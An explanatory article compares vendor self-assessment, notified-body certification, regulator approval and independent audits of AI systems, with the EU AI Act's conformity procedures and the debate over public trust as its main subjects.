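# Independent evaluation of AI systems compared with conformity assessment by the vendor or regulator

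## What is conformity assessment, and how does an independent audit differ?

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Toys, medical devices and radio equipment go through some form of it, and European law now requires it for AI systems classed as high-risk. The vendor, meaning the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, assesses most of these systems itself. Critics argue that no vendor is objective enough about its own product to earn public confidence, and some doubt that a regulator would do better. They would rather have outside evaluators, organised like the external auditors of company accounts, check AI systems for safety, ethics and bias.

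This dispute is partly over evidence about how auditors behave and partly the result of loose vocabulary. A conformity assessment is not necessarily a company certifying itself, and an audit is not necessarily an outsider exposing a company's faults, although people often use the terms that way.

### The tools

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives the standard definition of the term as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The definition does not specify who must do the demonstrating, and an assessment can find that the requirements are not fulfilled.

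Suppose a company sells a program that reads job applications and picks candidates for interview, and a rule requires the program to treat equally qualified men and women alike. *Testing* means measuring a characteristic of the program by a set procedure, such as running ten thousand old applications through it and comparing pass rates for equally qualified men and women. *Inspection* relies more on expert judgement: a specialist examines the program's design and decides whether it conforms to the rule. An *audit* gathers records and other information and compares them with requirements fixed beforehand. For example, an auditor might check whether the vendor follows its written procedures for reviewing complaints from rejected applicants.

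Testing and inspection produce evidence. Attestation is the separate step of stating publicly that the product passes. It is called a *declaration* of conformity when the vendor makes the statement and a *certification* when a third party does. *Accreditation* is an authoritative body's attestation that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its job. RTAU's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), a blog post from a British government unit, gives the example of the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which accredits laboratories that test for asbestos.

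A vendor's declaration can be sensible. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), say that schemes generally rely on one when a faulty product would do little harm, when penalties deter cheating, or when the authorities can pull bad products off the market. According to StandardsPortal.org's guide to the *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, assessment should generally be more independent when the perceived risk is greater, but an over-designed procedure raises costs and delays products for little gain. The choice for an AI system therefore depends on whether its risk justifies the added cost and delay of a more independent assessment.

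### First, second and third parties

A first-party assessment is done by the vendor, a second-party assessment by its customer, and a third-party assessment by a body that is neither. Authors disagree about which category consultants and regulators belong to.

If a vendor hires a consulting firm to audit its job-screening program, the audit may be classified as first-, second- or third-party, depending on the definition used. Under ISO/IEC definitions, it is a first-party activity if the firm acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, call it a second-party audit because they reserve "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, would probably call it third-party, since their example is a non-profit organisation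 that Facebook engaged to study the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. They add that some people would refuse to call such paid work "external" oversight. Readers therefore learn little from a press release that announces a "third-party audit".

Sources also disagree about how to classify regulators. ISO/IEC count them as second parties, reasoning that they represent users' interests, while Raji and colleagues and Hartmann and colleagues treat them as third parties. If the parties are simply divided into vendor, customer and neither, a regulator is a third party.

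Conformity assessment ranges from self-assessment by the manufacturer to checks by an outside body. European product law offers manufacturers sixteen procedures, called modules. The technical report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, sets them out in full. Under module A, the manufacturer vouches for both design and production without outside review. Under module B, a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to do this work, examines the design and issues a certificate. Under module G, the notified body verifies every product.

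An independent audit can also be a conformity assessment. The standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes, lays down who may audit and certify a company's AI management system, meaning the way it organises its work on AI. An outside firm that does this is auditing and assessing conformity in the same act. (The resulting certificate covers the company's processes. It would not show that a particular screening program treats women fairly.)

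An assessment called an "audit" may not involve anyone from outside the organization. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published audits of how AI components fit together in larger systems and found that most had no external, independent auditor. More than 66% were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that this work looks more like evaluation than formal auditing.

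### Five features that matter more than the label

Raji and colleagues conclude that the specific arrangements of an audit scheme matter more than its name. Five features matter most when comparing vendors, regulators and outside evaluators: who writes the criteria, who gathers the evidence, who judges it, who pays, and who sees the result.

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not in others. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute, a government body, took part in an international joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, report that Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili, but found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Across this and their other cases, they found that evaluators who designed the tests without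 controlling the computers, data and model access never achieved more than partial independence.

An independent assessor can also rely on evidence that comes mostly from the vendor. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a medical AI device can be sold, but Raji and colleagues describe it as largely deferring to companies' own benchmarks, based on limited and retrospective data.

The table below compares five arrangements for assessing the job-screening program. The cases are typical, and details vary by scheme. The second and third rows are hypothetical for this product in Europe, where the AI Act has vendors assess their own recruitment software.

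| Arrangement | Who writes the criteria? | Who gathers the evidence? | Who judges it? | Who pays? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's self-declaration | Lawmakers and standards bodies; the vendor fills the gaps | The vendor's engineers, who run old applications through the program | The vendor | The vendor | Employers see the declaration; the test records stay with the vendor unless an authority asks |
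| Notified body's certificate | Lawmakers and standards bodies | Mostly the vendor; the notified body can demand more tests or run its own | The notified body | The vendor, through a fee | Employers see the certificate; the vendor gets the detailed reasons |
| Regulator's own approval | Lawmakers and the regulator | Mostly the vendor, in its application | The regulator's staff | Taxpayers, often with a fee from the vendor | The public sees the decision and perhaps a summary |
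| Commissioned external audit | The vendor and the auditor, in their contract, unless a law or standard sets them | The auditor, with whatever data and access the vendor grants | The auditor | The vendor | The vendor first; the contract settles what anyone else sees |
| Uninvited outside research | The researcher | The researcher, who submits matched applications that differ only in the name | The researcher, and then critics | A university, charity or newspaper | Anyone, once the researcher publishes |

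The vendor pays both notified bodies and commissioned auditors, although a notified body holds a public designation and a commissioned auditor has only a contract. A self-declaration at least measures the program against rules that somebody else wrote, even though it looks like the weakest arrangement in the table. That is better than vendors writing the tests themselves. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, as saying in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A commissioned audit can share part of this weakness if the vendor persuades the auditor to examine only a narrow set of questions.

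HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts of that audit as evidence that a company that controls publication can distort even an outsider's audit.

Uninvited researchers are financially independent and free to publish, but they have poor access to the system. The researcher who submits matched applications can see that the program prefers one name to another but usually can't see why. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) does not count such work as an audit, because it requires an audit to have formal access to the system and a definite outcome, such as pass or fail. However, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that more data or computing power may make an important audit possible even when a company refuses to give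 access to its model.

### Independence is not objectivity

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome of an assessment. An outsider can check much of an assessor's independence by looking at contracts, shareholdings and career histories. It is much harder to observe whether an assessor is objective, meaning that they judge by the evidence alone. This is presumably why rules for assessors cover independence at such length.

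Independence and impartiality can exist separately. Raji and colleagues recount that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked the publication of their critiques of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Nothing suggests that these employees misread the evidence, but they lacked the power to make their findings count. Protecting honest findings from suppression may be the best argument for independence. A researcher who owes the vendor nothing may still be partial, perhaps because they want a scandal or have built a career on one measure of bias.

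Carnahan and Phelps quote the older official definition of an audit as a "systematic, independent, documented process". The 2020 edition of the standard drops "independent" but still requires the auditor to evaluate information objectively. A vendor's internal audit therefore meets the current definition, so the word "independent" in "independent audit" is not redundant.

Independence from the vendor may also be too narrow a test. Adan and colleagues say evaluators should be free of undue influence from whoever supplies their infrastructure, and should have the means to repeat their tests and the institutional stability to continue their work. A university group that tests the screening program on free computing credits from the vendor's parent company would pass a simple check for payment but fail the requirement on infrastructure suppliers.

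### Checking compliance and looking for unknown faults

An assessor who is independent and objective can still miss problems, because what they find depends on what they set out to look for.

Compliance checking compares a system with criteria set before the work begins. Its advantages are that two competent assessors should reach the same answer, buyers can compare products, and a clear pass or fail gives people something to act on. For this reason, ForHumanity, an organisation that writes audit rules for AI, wants every rule to be binary and unambiguous, according to *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI, later renamed RTAU). But the verdict covers only what the criteria cover. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, which cannot be shown to be safe by a standard that covers the electrical safety of the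 cord but ignores the heating element.

Open-ended evaluation starts without a complete list of faults. The job-screening program might pass its test on men and women and still mark down anyone with a two-year gap in employment, which would hurt carers and people who have been seriously ill, because nobody wrote a criterion for employment gaps. CDEI note that assessors cannot rely on rules alone for open-ended risks and need more individual judgement, for instance on whether a single decision was fair in its context. The result is vaguer, because if an open-ended search finds nothing, the program may be sound or the searchers may have looked in the wrong place.

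NIST, which had no product of its own to protect, ran regular public tests of commercial face recognition systems for years. Yet until 2019, Raji and colleagues write, those tests did not measure differences between demographic groups, so they missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. NIST began measuring these differences after Gender Shades, an outside audit by researchers who were looking for that kind of gap. NIST's independence had not helped it find the gap, because it had not tested for one.

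In practice, vendors and regulators seem mostly to check compliance, while outsiders do more open-ended evaluation. Hartmann and colleagues draw a similar distinction, saying that conformity assessments aim at compliance while audits by researchers and civil society aim to prevent or uncover harm. There are exceptions, since a vendor can pay its own staff to attack the product in any way they can think of, and an outside auditor can just work through a checklist.

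In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors of the most advanced AI companies to do some of both. The auditors would verify specific claims by the company and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, but they would also define metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating the ones the company had picked. This fits poorly with ISO/IEC's approach, in which the requirements are set before the audit. Brundage and colleagues also recognise that auditors who choose their own criteria can reach different verdicts on the same system, which gives a company a reason to look for a more lenient auditor.

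## Who checks an AI system under the EU AI Act?

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024, vendors check most high-risk systems themselves. A notified body must check some biometric systems and AI in certain regulated products. Occasionally, a public authority does this instead. The underlying duties do not bind vendors yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

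A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of its role in a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires a third-party assessment. High-risk systems must generally meet Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

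### Internal control

The job-screening program falls under point 4 of Annex III, which covers employment. *Article 43*, on the European Commission's site, requires vendors of systems under points 2 to 8 to use internal control, a first-party assessment without a notified body. A vendor can still commission an outside audit, but no notified body can certify the program under the Act.

*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of Annex VI, sets out the whole procedure in less than a page. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, which requires written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the program, handling data and reporting serious incidents. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the program meets Articles 8 to 15. It also verifies that its design process and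 its monitoring of the program after sale match the documentation.

Judging whether the program meets Articles 8 to 15 is the hard part. Article 10 requires the vendor to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but the Act sets no limit on how much the pass rates of equally qualified men and women may differ. The vendor's staff choose the measure, run the old applications through the program and decide whether a gap of, say, three percentage points is acceptable.

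A manager then signs the EU declaration of conformity, which makes the vendor legally responsible for the claim that the program complies with the Act. The vendor keeps the declaration for ten years, adds a digital CE marking (the letters that show conformity with EU law) and registers the program in a public EU database. The entry includes the declaration and the instructions for use but not the technical documentation, which nobody outside the company has to read before employers start using the program.

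Vendors also decide whether their own systems are high-risk. A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the requirements if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting files. The vendor must register the system and write down its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see. The job-screening program can't be exempted this way because the Act classifies any Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk.

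A vendor that substantially modifies the program must assess it again. However, if the program keeps learning from employers' choices, changes that the vendor described in advance in its documentation do not require a new assessment.

### Notified bodies and biometric systems

Biometric systems, listed in point 1 of Annex III, are the exception to internal control. They include systems that recognise people at a distance by comparing them with a database (remote identification), sort people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity, or recognise emotions.

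A vendor might sell a stadium operator a program that searches recorded video for faces on a watchlist. If harmonised standards cover Articles 8 to 15 and the vendor applies them in full, it may either assess the program itself, which the Act calls internal control, or use an outside assessor called a notified body. It has the same choice if it follows common specifications, substitute rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. If neither exists, or the vendor has applied the standards only in part, it must use a notified body. This requirement is therefore partly temporary, because once a full set of standards exists, a vendor that follows them can assess its own program.

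Under Annex VII (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the vendor chooses a notified body and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another. The notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data and ask for further tests. If the vendor's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It gets access to the trained model's parameters only when other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

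If the program passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years and returns for periodic audits. If the program fails because of its training data, the vendor must retrain it before applying again. The rules require a far deeper examination than internal control does, but notified bodies have missed serious faults in other products, including breast implants.

When the police, an immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority, the public body that oversees products on sale, acts as the notified body, and the vendor can't choose another. For police systems this is usually the national data protection authority, and for EU institutions it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

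This rule covers only biometric systems assessed under Annex VII. A vendor that has applied a full set of standards can therefore still choose internal control for a biometric program it sells to the police. A program that helps detectives judge the reliability of evidence also goes through internal control, because it isn't biometric. Under the rule, an authority that issues a certificate may later have to investigate a system it approved.

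The Omnibus nominally added another public assessor, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. (Separate rules cover the general-purpose models themselves.) When one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, but the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies. The vendor pays the notified body directly but apparently no longer chooses it.

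### AI inside regulated products

A program that marks suspected tumours on scans is a medical device. EU medical-device law generally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software, and Article 43 of the AI Act adds the Act's requirements to that assessment instead of creating a second one. The same notified body assesses clinical safety, data quality, human oversight and the quality management system that the AI Act requires.

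Notified bodies for medical devices may assess AI systems under their existing designation if the authorities that granted it have checked their independence and their competence in AI. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. A toymaker that adds high-risk AI keeps this option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all of Articles 8 to 15. In the Omnibus, the European Union clarified that high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require a notified body. It also moved machinery out of this route, leaving the detailed AI requirements for machines to machinery law. By August 2027, the Commission must decide where other product laws already give enough protection that particular AI Act requirements can be limited.

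The table shows who signs what in each example. It assumes that the standards for face-search programs are still incomplete.

| | Job-screening program | Face search for a stadium | Face search for the police | AI that reads medical scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses it? | The vendor | A notified body that the vendor picks | Usually the data protection authority | A notified body for medical devices |
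| Who signs a certificate? | Nobody | The notified body | The authority | The notified body |
| Who signs the declaration of conformity? | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor, in one declaration for both laws |
| Where does the vendor register it? | Public EU database for AI | Public EU database for AI | Non-public section of that database | EU database for medical devices |
| When do the duties start? | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

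### Who writes the standards

The Act's requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and harmonised standards are meant to turn such terms into procedures engineers can follow. Vendors may show compliance in other ways, but those who follow the standards get a presumption of conformity. An authority that doubts the job-screening program then has to show that the program breaks the law despite meeting the standard.

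CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. They are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. According to the Commission, its officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft. National members then comment and vote on the draft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits its reference to the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins only after that.

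This lets a technical committee influence questions that are not purely technical. If a standard fixed an acceptable gap between men's and women's pass rates, the committee would in effect decide how much unequal treatment the law tolerates. The vendor would make that decision if the standard only listed steps for measuring the gap.

Who takes part in developing the standards therefore matters. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the first standard from the beginning, according to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process was, and in November 2026 asked it to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

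To speed up publication, CEN and CENELEC (2025) also announced in October 2025 that they would skip the final formal vote on delayed standards if the earlier vote, called the enquiry, was positive. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, so a standard could be published with a flaw that a national body had already pointed out.

### Why the duties start late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and a new request gave them until August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, confirms that only one harmonised standard had appeared by that month.

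That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It doesn't change who checks a biometric system, although CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The Estonian standards body EVS links it especially to Article 17, on how the vendor organises its work, whereas the choice between internal control and a notified body depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15. So a face-search software vendor that follows EN 18286 in full still needs a notified body.

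The missing standards will not be ready soon. CEN and CENELEC sent their draft risk management standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to national members for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards lists publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard (*prEN 18229-1*). EN 18286 took legal effect three months after adoption. At that pace, the logging standard would take effect around the end of August 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

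Notified bodies are late too. BSI (2026), a British standards and certification company, announced in March that it had temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council to assess biometric AI. The testing company DEKRA says it was the first to receive accreditation under the Act. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* calls DEKRA "officially authorized", but a national authority must still designate an accredited organisation and notify the Commission. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states have been slow to appoint these authorities, which could delay medical devices.

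The European Union said it postponed the duties because standards were late and national preparations were slow. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. Article 43 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the definition of a high-risk system does not apply yet, so vendors have no systems to assess under it.

The Act also exempts older systems from conformity assessment until their design changes significantly. The job-screening program would qualify if the vendor first sold it in November 2027. The exemption covers every later copy of the same model, which gives vendors a reason to release early. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

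### Why the law relies on vendors

*Recital 125*, on the European Commission's site, calls third-party assessment of high-risk AI important but limits it, "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers' experience is in product safety and AI systems outside regulated products carry different kinds of risk. It says vendors should therefore assess those systems themselves, with biometrics as the only exception.

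Events since then support the worry about certifiers. If the Act had required notified bodies to assess all hiring, credit and school-admission software, vendors would probably have faced long queues. The certifiers would also have had no agreed standards to apply, so their certificates might have meant little.

But the certifiers' inexperience does not make vendors good judges. A software company may know no more about discrimination than a certifier does, and it loses money if its own product fails the assessment. The argument from different risks is weaker still. A face-search program can invade privacy and treat ethnic groups unequally, and a hiring program can do much the same harm, yet the legislators wanted an outsider to check the face-search program. Perhaps they thought biometric harms were more serious, but they gave a different argument.

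The "initial phase" also has no end date. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other areas in Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It is hard to see where that capacity would come from, because the Omnibus lists the AI types for which an organisation can seek designation, and biometrics is the only Annex III area on the list. A certifier therefore can't gain experience with hiring software as a notified body.

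The Commission's 2021 proposal also relied on vendors. Among the uses in Annex III, it required outside assessment only for remote biometric identification. The final Act extended this requirement to emotion recognition and sorting by sensitive traits, but left vendors to assess everything else in Annex III. It also added a right for people to complain to the market surveillance authority.

Carnahan and Phelps give several grounds for relying on a vendor's declaration. Because high-risk AI can do serious harm, only penalties and the power to remove bad products from the market can support internal control.

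### Checks after the sale

Market surveillance authorities have strong powers on paper. They can demand the vendor's documentation, its training and test data, and its source code if documents and tests prove insufficient. Vendors must report serious incidents to them, normally within 15 days. The authorities can order a vendor to correct or withdraw a system, even one that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

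If the vendor built the job-screening program on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office has these powers instead. It can also enter the vendor's premises, question staff and appoint independent outside auditors to help it monitor compliance.

A vendor that breaks the rules for high-risk systems, for instance by skipping the conformity assessment, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine for giving misleading information to an authority or a notified body can reach €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small companies and, since the Omnibus, somewhat larger ones, the limit is the lower figure.

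How far this deters vendors depends on their chance of getting caught, and the arrangements for catching them look weaker. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule in naming their authorities a week before the August 2025 deadline. Even a well-staffed authority needs some sign of trouble to act on. A woman rejected by the job-screening program sees only her own result, and she would need to see those of many other applicants to suspect bias.

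Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights could help to find such patterns. The original Act let them request documentation directly from a vendor. Since the Omnibus, they must ask the market surveillance authority, which obtains it from the vendor if necessary. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws. Hartmann and colleagues objected in 2024 that the Act gave researchers and civil society groups no access to data for their own audits, and the Omnibus has not changed that.

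## Why might conformity assessment fail to win public confidence?

A woman rejected by the job-screening program can't tell whether it treated her fairly. Once the EU AI Act's duties apply, she will be able to look up the vendor's declaration that the program complies, but the vendor will have been the only one to check. Critics think this gives her little reason for confidence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

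1. Members of the public can't inspect an AI system themselves.
2. They must therefore rely on somebody else's word about it.
3. The vendor's word is weak, because the vendor gains from a favourable verdict.
4. The regulator's word may be weak too, because regulators often work from the vendor's documents and may answer to politicians with other aims.
5. So only a verdict from someone free of both the vendor and political pressure can justify public confidence.

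Supporters of outside audits accept different parts of this argument. Much of the theory comes from *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021). Knowles and Richards point out that most people do not choose to use AI but are subject to it, like the rejected applicant. They argue that these people need "the sanction of authority", meaning confirmation from expert auditors that a system can be trusted. But they accept regulators as the auditors, so they do not hold premise 4.

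ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI systems* proposes regular, mandatory audits by independent certifying bodies, modelled on the auditing of company accounts. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, endorses self-assessment but calls it "unlikely to be sufficient". *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, by Avin, Belfield and colleagues (*Science*, 2021), argues that an outside auditor can examine information that a vendor cannot publish, such as users' private data, and then report whether the vendor's claims are true. It adds that this builds trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences.

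### Can people judge AI systems for themselves?

*Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) notes that users often cannot verify a system's quality before or after using it, because a system that looks accurate may have hidden defects.

Knowles and Richards use a standard model from research on trust at work to explain the difficulty. A person first forms a belief about a colleague's ability, goodwill and integrity, then decides whether to accept the risk of relying on them, and then acts. A job applicant screened by software has trouble at each stage. She lacks the expertise to assess the program and may not know that one is involved, she can't estimate the risk, and she has no real choice if most employers in her field use similar software. Knowles and Richards conclude that public distrust will not discipline vendors as a boycott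 might.

Even a mathematical proof that an AI system behaves as required would leave most customers relying on someone's word. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a proof could work for a program that invests people's savings. Engineers write the program and a desired property as logical formulas, for example that a customer who dislikes risk always gets a low-risk portfolio. A solver then either proves that the property holds for every possible customer or produces a customer for whom it fails. Testing can't give this guarantee, because it covers only the cases somebody tried. But most customers can't follow the proof any better than they can follow the program, so they would still need someone to tell them that the proof is sound and that it covers the property they care about.

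Knowles and Richards argue that people rely on institutions more than on individuals or products. Patients rarely check a doctor's degree, but they recognise the white coat, know that doctors have rules, and assume that somebody has the power to punish doctors who break them. Knowles and Richards take these three elements (symbols, norms and power) from the sociologist Anthony Giddens and find all of them underdeveloped in AI. Companies and governments have published plenty of ethical principles, but the public has seen few penalties.

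Knowles and Richards think that explaining to the public how an AI system works would reduce trust, because it would imply that people have to do the checking themselves. They would rather see companies and regulators announce when they have found a harmful system and withdrawn it. Their argument is plausible, but Knowles and Richards ran no survey or experiment, so their claim that people distrust AI because institutions are lacking remains a hypothesis.

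### The vendor's stake, and the case for self-assessment

Vendors have an interest in passing their own products. The standards body IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest". Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don’t Trust the Process*, add that competition tempts developers to misstate how well their systems perform, and that this is easier when outsiders have little access. Companies usually cite trade secrets, privacy and security as reasons for restricting access.

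There are nevertheless serious arguments for self-assessment, and companies and trade groups put many of them to NTIA. The vendor's engineers already have the training data, the earlier versions and the customer complaints. They can find a fault while they are still designing the program, when it is easier to fix, whereas an auditor who arrives a month before launch may find it too late. Internal assessment also produces records that an outside auditor needs later. If the vendor of the job-screening program kept no logs of its tests on men's and women's applications, an auditor would have no earlier results to work from.

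NTIA also accepted that internal evaluation was more mature than independent evaluation in 2024. The comments it cites came from business groups and a software company, all of which had a stake in the answer, but NTIA itself thought internal evaluation suited many companies at the time.

BSA, a trade group for software companies, told NTIA that if firms had to publish their internal assessments, they would examine their products less thoroughly and find fewer problems. This may well be true, but an assessment that is honest only if it stays private can't reassure the public. Avin and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an auditor reads the private material and publishes only a conclusion. That would ease the problem but might not remove it, since engineers may also write more guardedly for an auditor who can fail their product.

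The defence shows that vendors are well placed to find faults, but not that they will report or fix them. NTIA concedes that the effect of an internal evaluation depends on "how much management cares". Knowles and Richards make a similar point about company ethics boards, which they consider useful but insufficient because a board is still part of the company. They also worry that if every company certifies itself in its own way, the public will stop believing any of the certificates.

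Sometimes only the vendor can evaluate a system, because it can't easily or securely give outsiders enough access. For these cases, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, suggested to NTIA that AI companies publicly state which dangerous capabilities they test for, how they run the tests and what they would do if they found one. The public would still have to trust the vendor to report the results truthfully, but outsiders could at least criticise the method and notice if the vendor broke a promise.

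### Is a regulator's word any better?

The argument is much weaker against regulators. One complaint is that they depend on vendors' documents, which is sometimes true. Raji and colleagues, for example, described the US Food and Drug Administration as largely deferring to companies' own benchmarks. But independent auditors usually depend on vendors' documents too. Knowles and Richards want auditors to work from standardised documentation, most of which the vendor would write. In the scheme set out in ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems*, the auditor bases its decision on "proofs supplied by the compliant entity". It matters more whether the assessor can demand further evidence or run its own tests. A regulator with legal powers may be better placed to do this than an auditor whose access depends on a contract.

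The other part is political. A government may want its AI industry to grow, or it may be a customer, as when the police buy face-search software. A private auditor doesn't have these aims, although it has a client. Politics would also affect the rules of an independent audit, since ForHumanity wants governments to approve its criteria. Knowles and Richards worry more about officials' competence than their motives. They think the US Congress's hearings with Facebook showed that elected officials know too little about technology to write good laws or punish companies that behave badly.

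In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 Swiss adults, in an open question, who should award a label to trustworthy AI systems. About 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. These respondents shared the critics' distrust of companies but not of the state. The answers are not especially encouraging for commercial auditors, which are also companies, although the percentages don't show whether respondents were thinking of vendors, audit firms or both. The survey recorded stated preferences in one country, and people elsewhere may trust their governments less.

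### Does it follow that independent auditors are the answer?

Even if vendors and regulators are both compromised, there may not be anyone better. The argument for outside auditors depends on their staying independent of the companies that pay them, and financial auditing gives reasons to doubt that they can.

ForHumanity addresses this objection with the worst example, Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting. ForHumanity blames Andersen's dual role, because the firm was in effect checking its own advice. US law has since restricted such arrangements, and ForHumanity has written similar limits into its licence for auditors. A firm that audits a vendor's AI may not sell that vendor other services, and neither of them may control the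 audit rules. These limits would have removed the conflict ForHumanity describes, but Andersen would still have had a strong reason to keep Enron happy, because it would have kept earning $25 million a year in audit fees.

ForHumanity lists eight things that lead people to trust: predictability, transparency, understanding, control, security, fairness, equity and morality. It argues that financial auditing supplies all of them. The rules are public, change slowly and are the same for every company, and an auditor who wrongly certifies a company can be liable. The auditor checks companies on society's behalf, so everyone else doesn't have to.

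Liability and common rules are real advantages over a vendor's declaration. ForHumanity's claim that society understands how financial audits work is doubtful, and is hard to reconcile with a scheme designed for people who can't check for themselves. ForHumanity also says, without giving a source, that 99.99% of audits are uneventful, but an audit may be uneventful because the company was sound or because the auditor missed something. It admits that determined fraudsters will always defeat transparent rules, and says that it designed its system for companies that want to comply.

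Many opponents of mandatory audits object that nobody has settled what the auditor should measure. The HR Policy Association, which represents employers' personnel departments, told NTIA that mature and accepted standards for auditing bias and fairness did not yet exist. The lack of standards is as good a reason to distrust a vendor's declaration of fairness as it is to distrust an auditor's certificate. Without a standard, the assessor has to choose the measure, and a vendor is more likely than an outside auditor to choose one that makes its product look good.

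ForHumanity's solution is to make audit criteria more detailed. It says it has written more than 3,400 lines of them, each of which a company either meets or fails. This works well for a question such as whether the vendor compared men's and women's pass rates, but less well for whether a gap of three percentage points is fair, where a yes-or-no rule only hides the judgement of whoever wrote it. Where no agreed standard exists, NTIA expects auditors to weigh several factors and calls on them to disclose what they examined and how.

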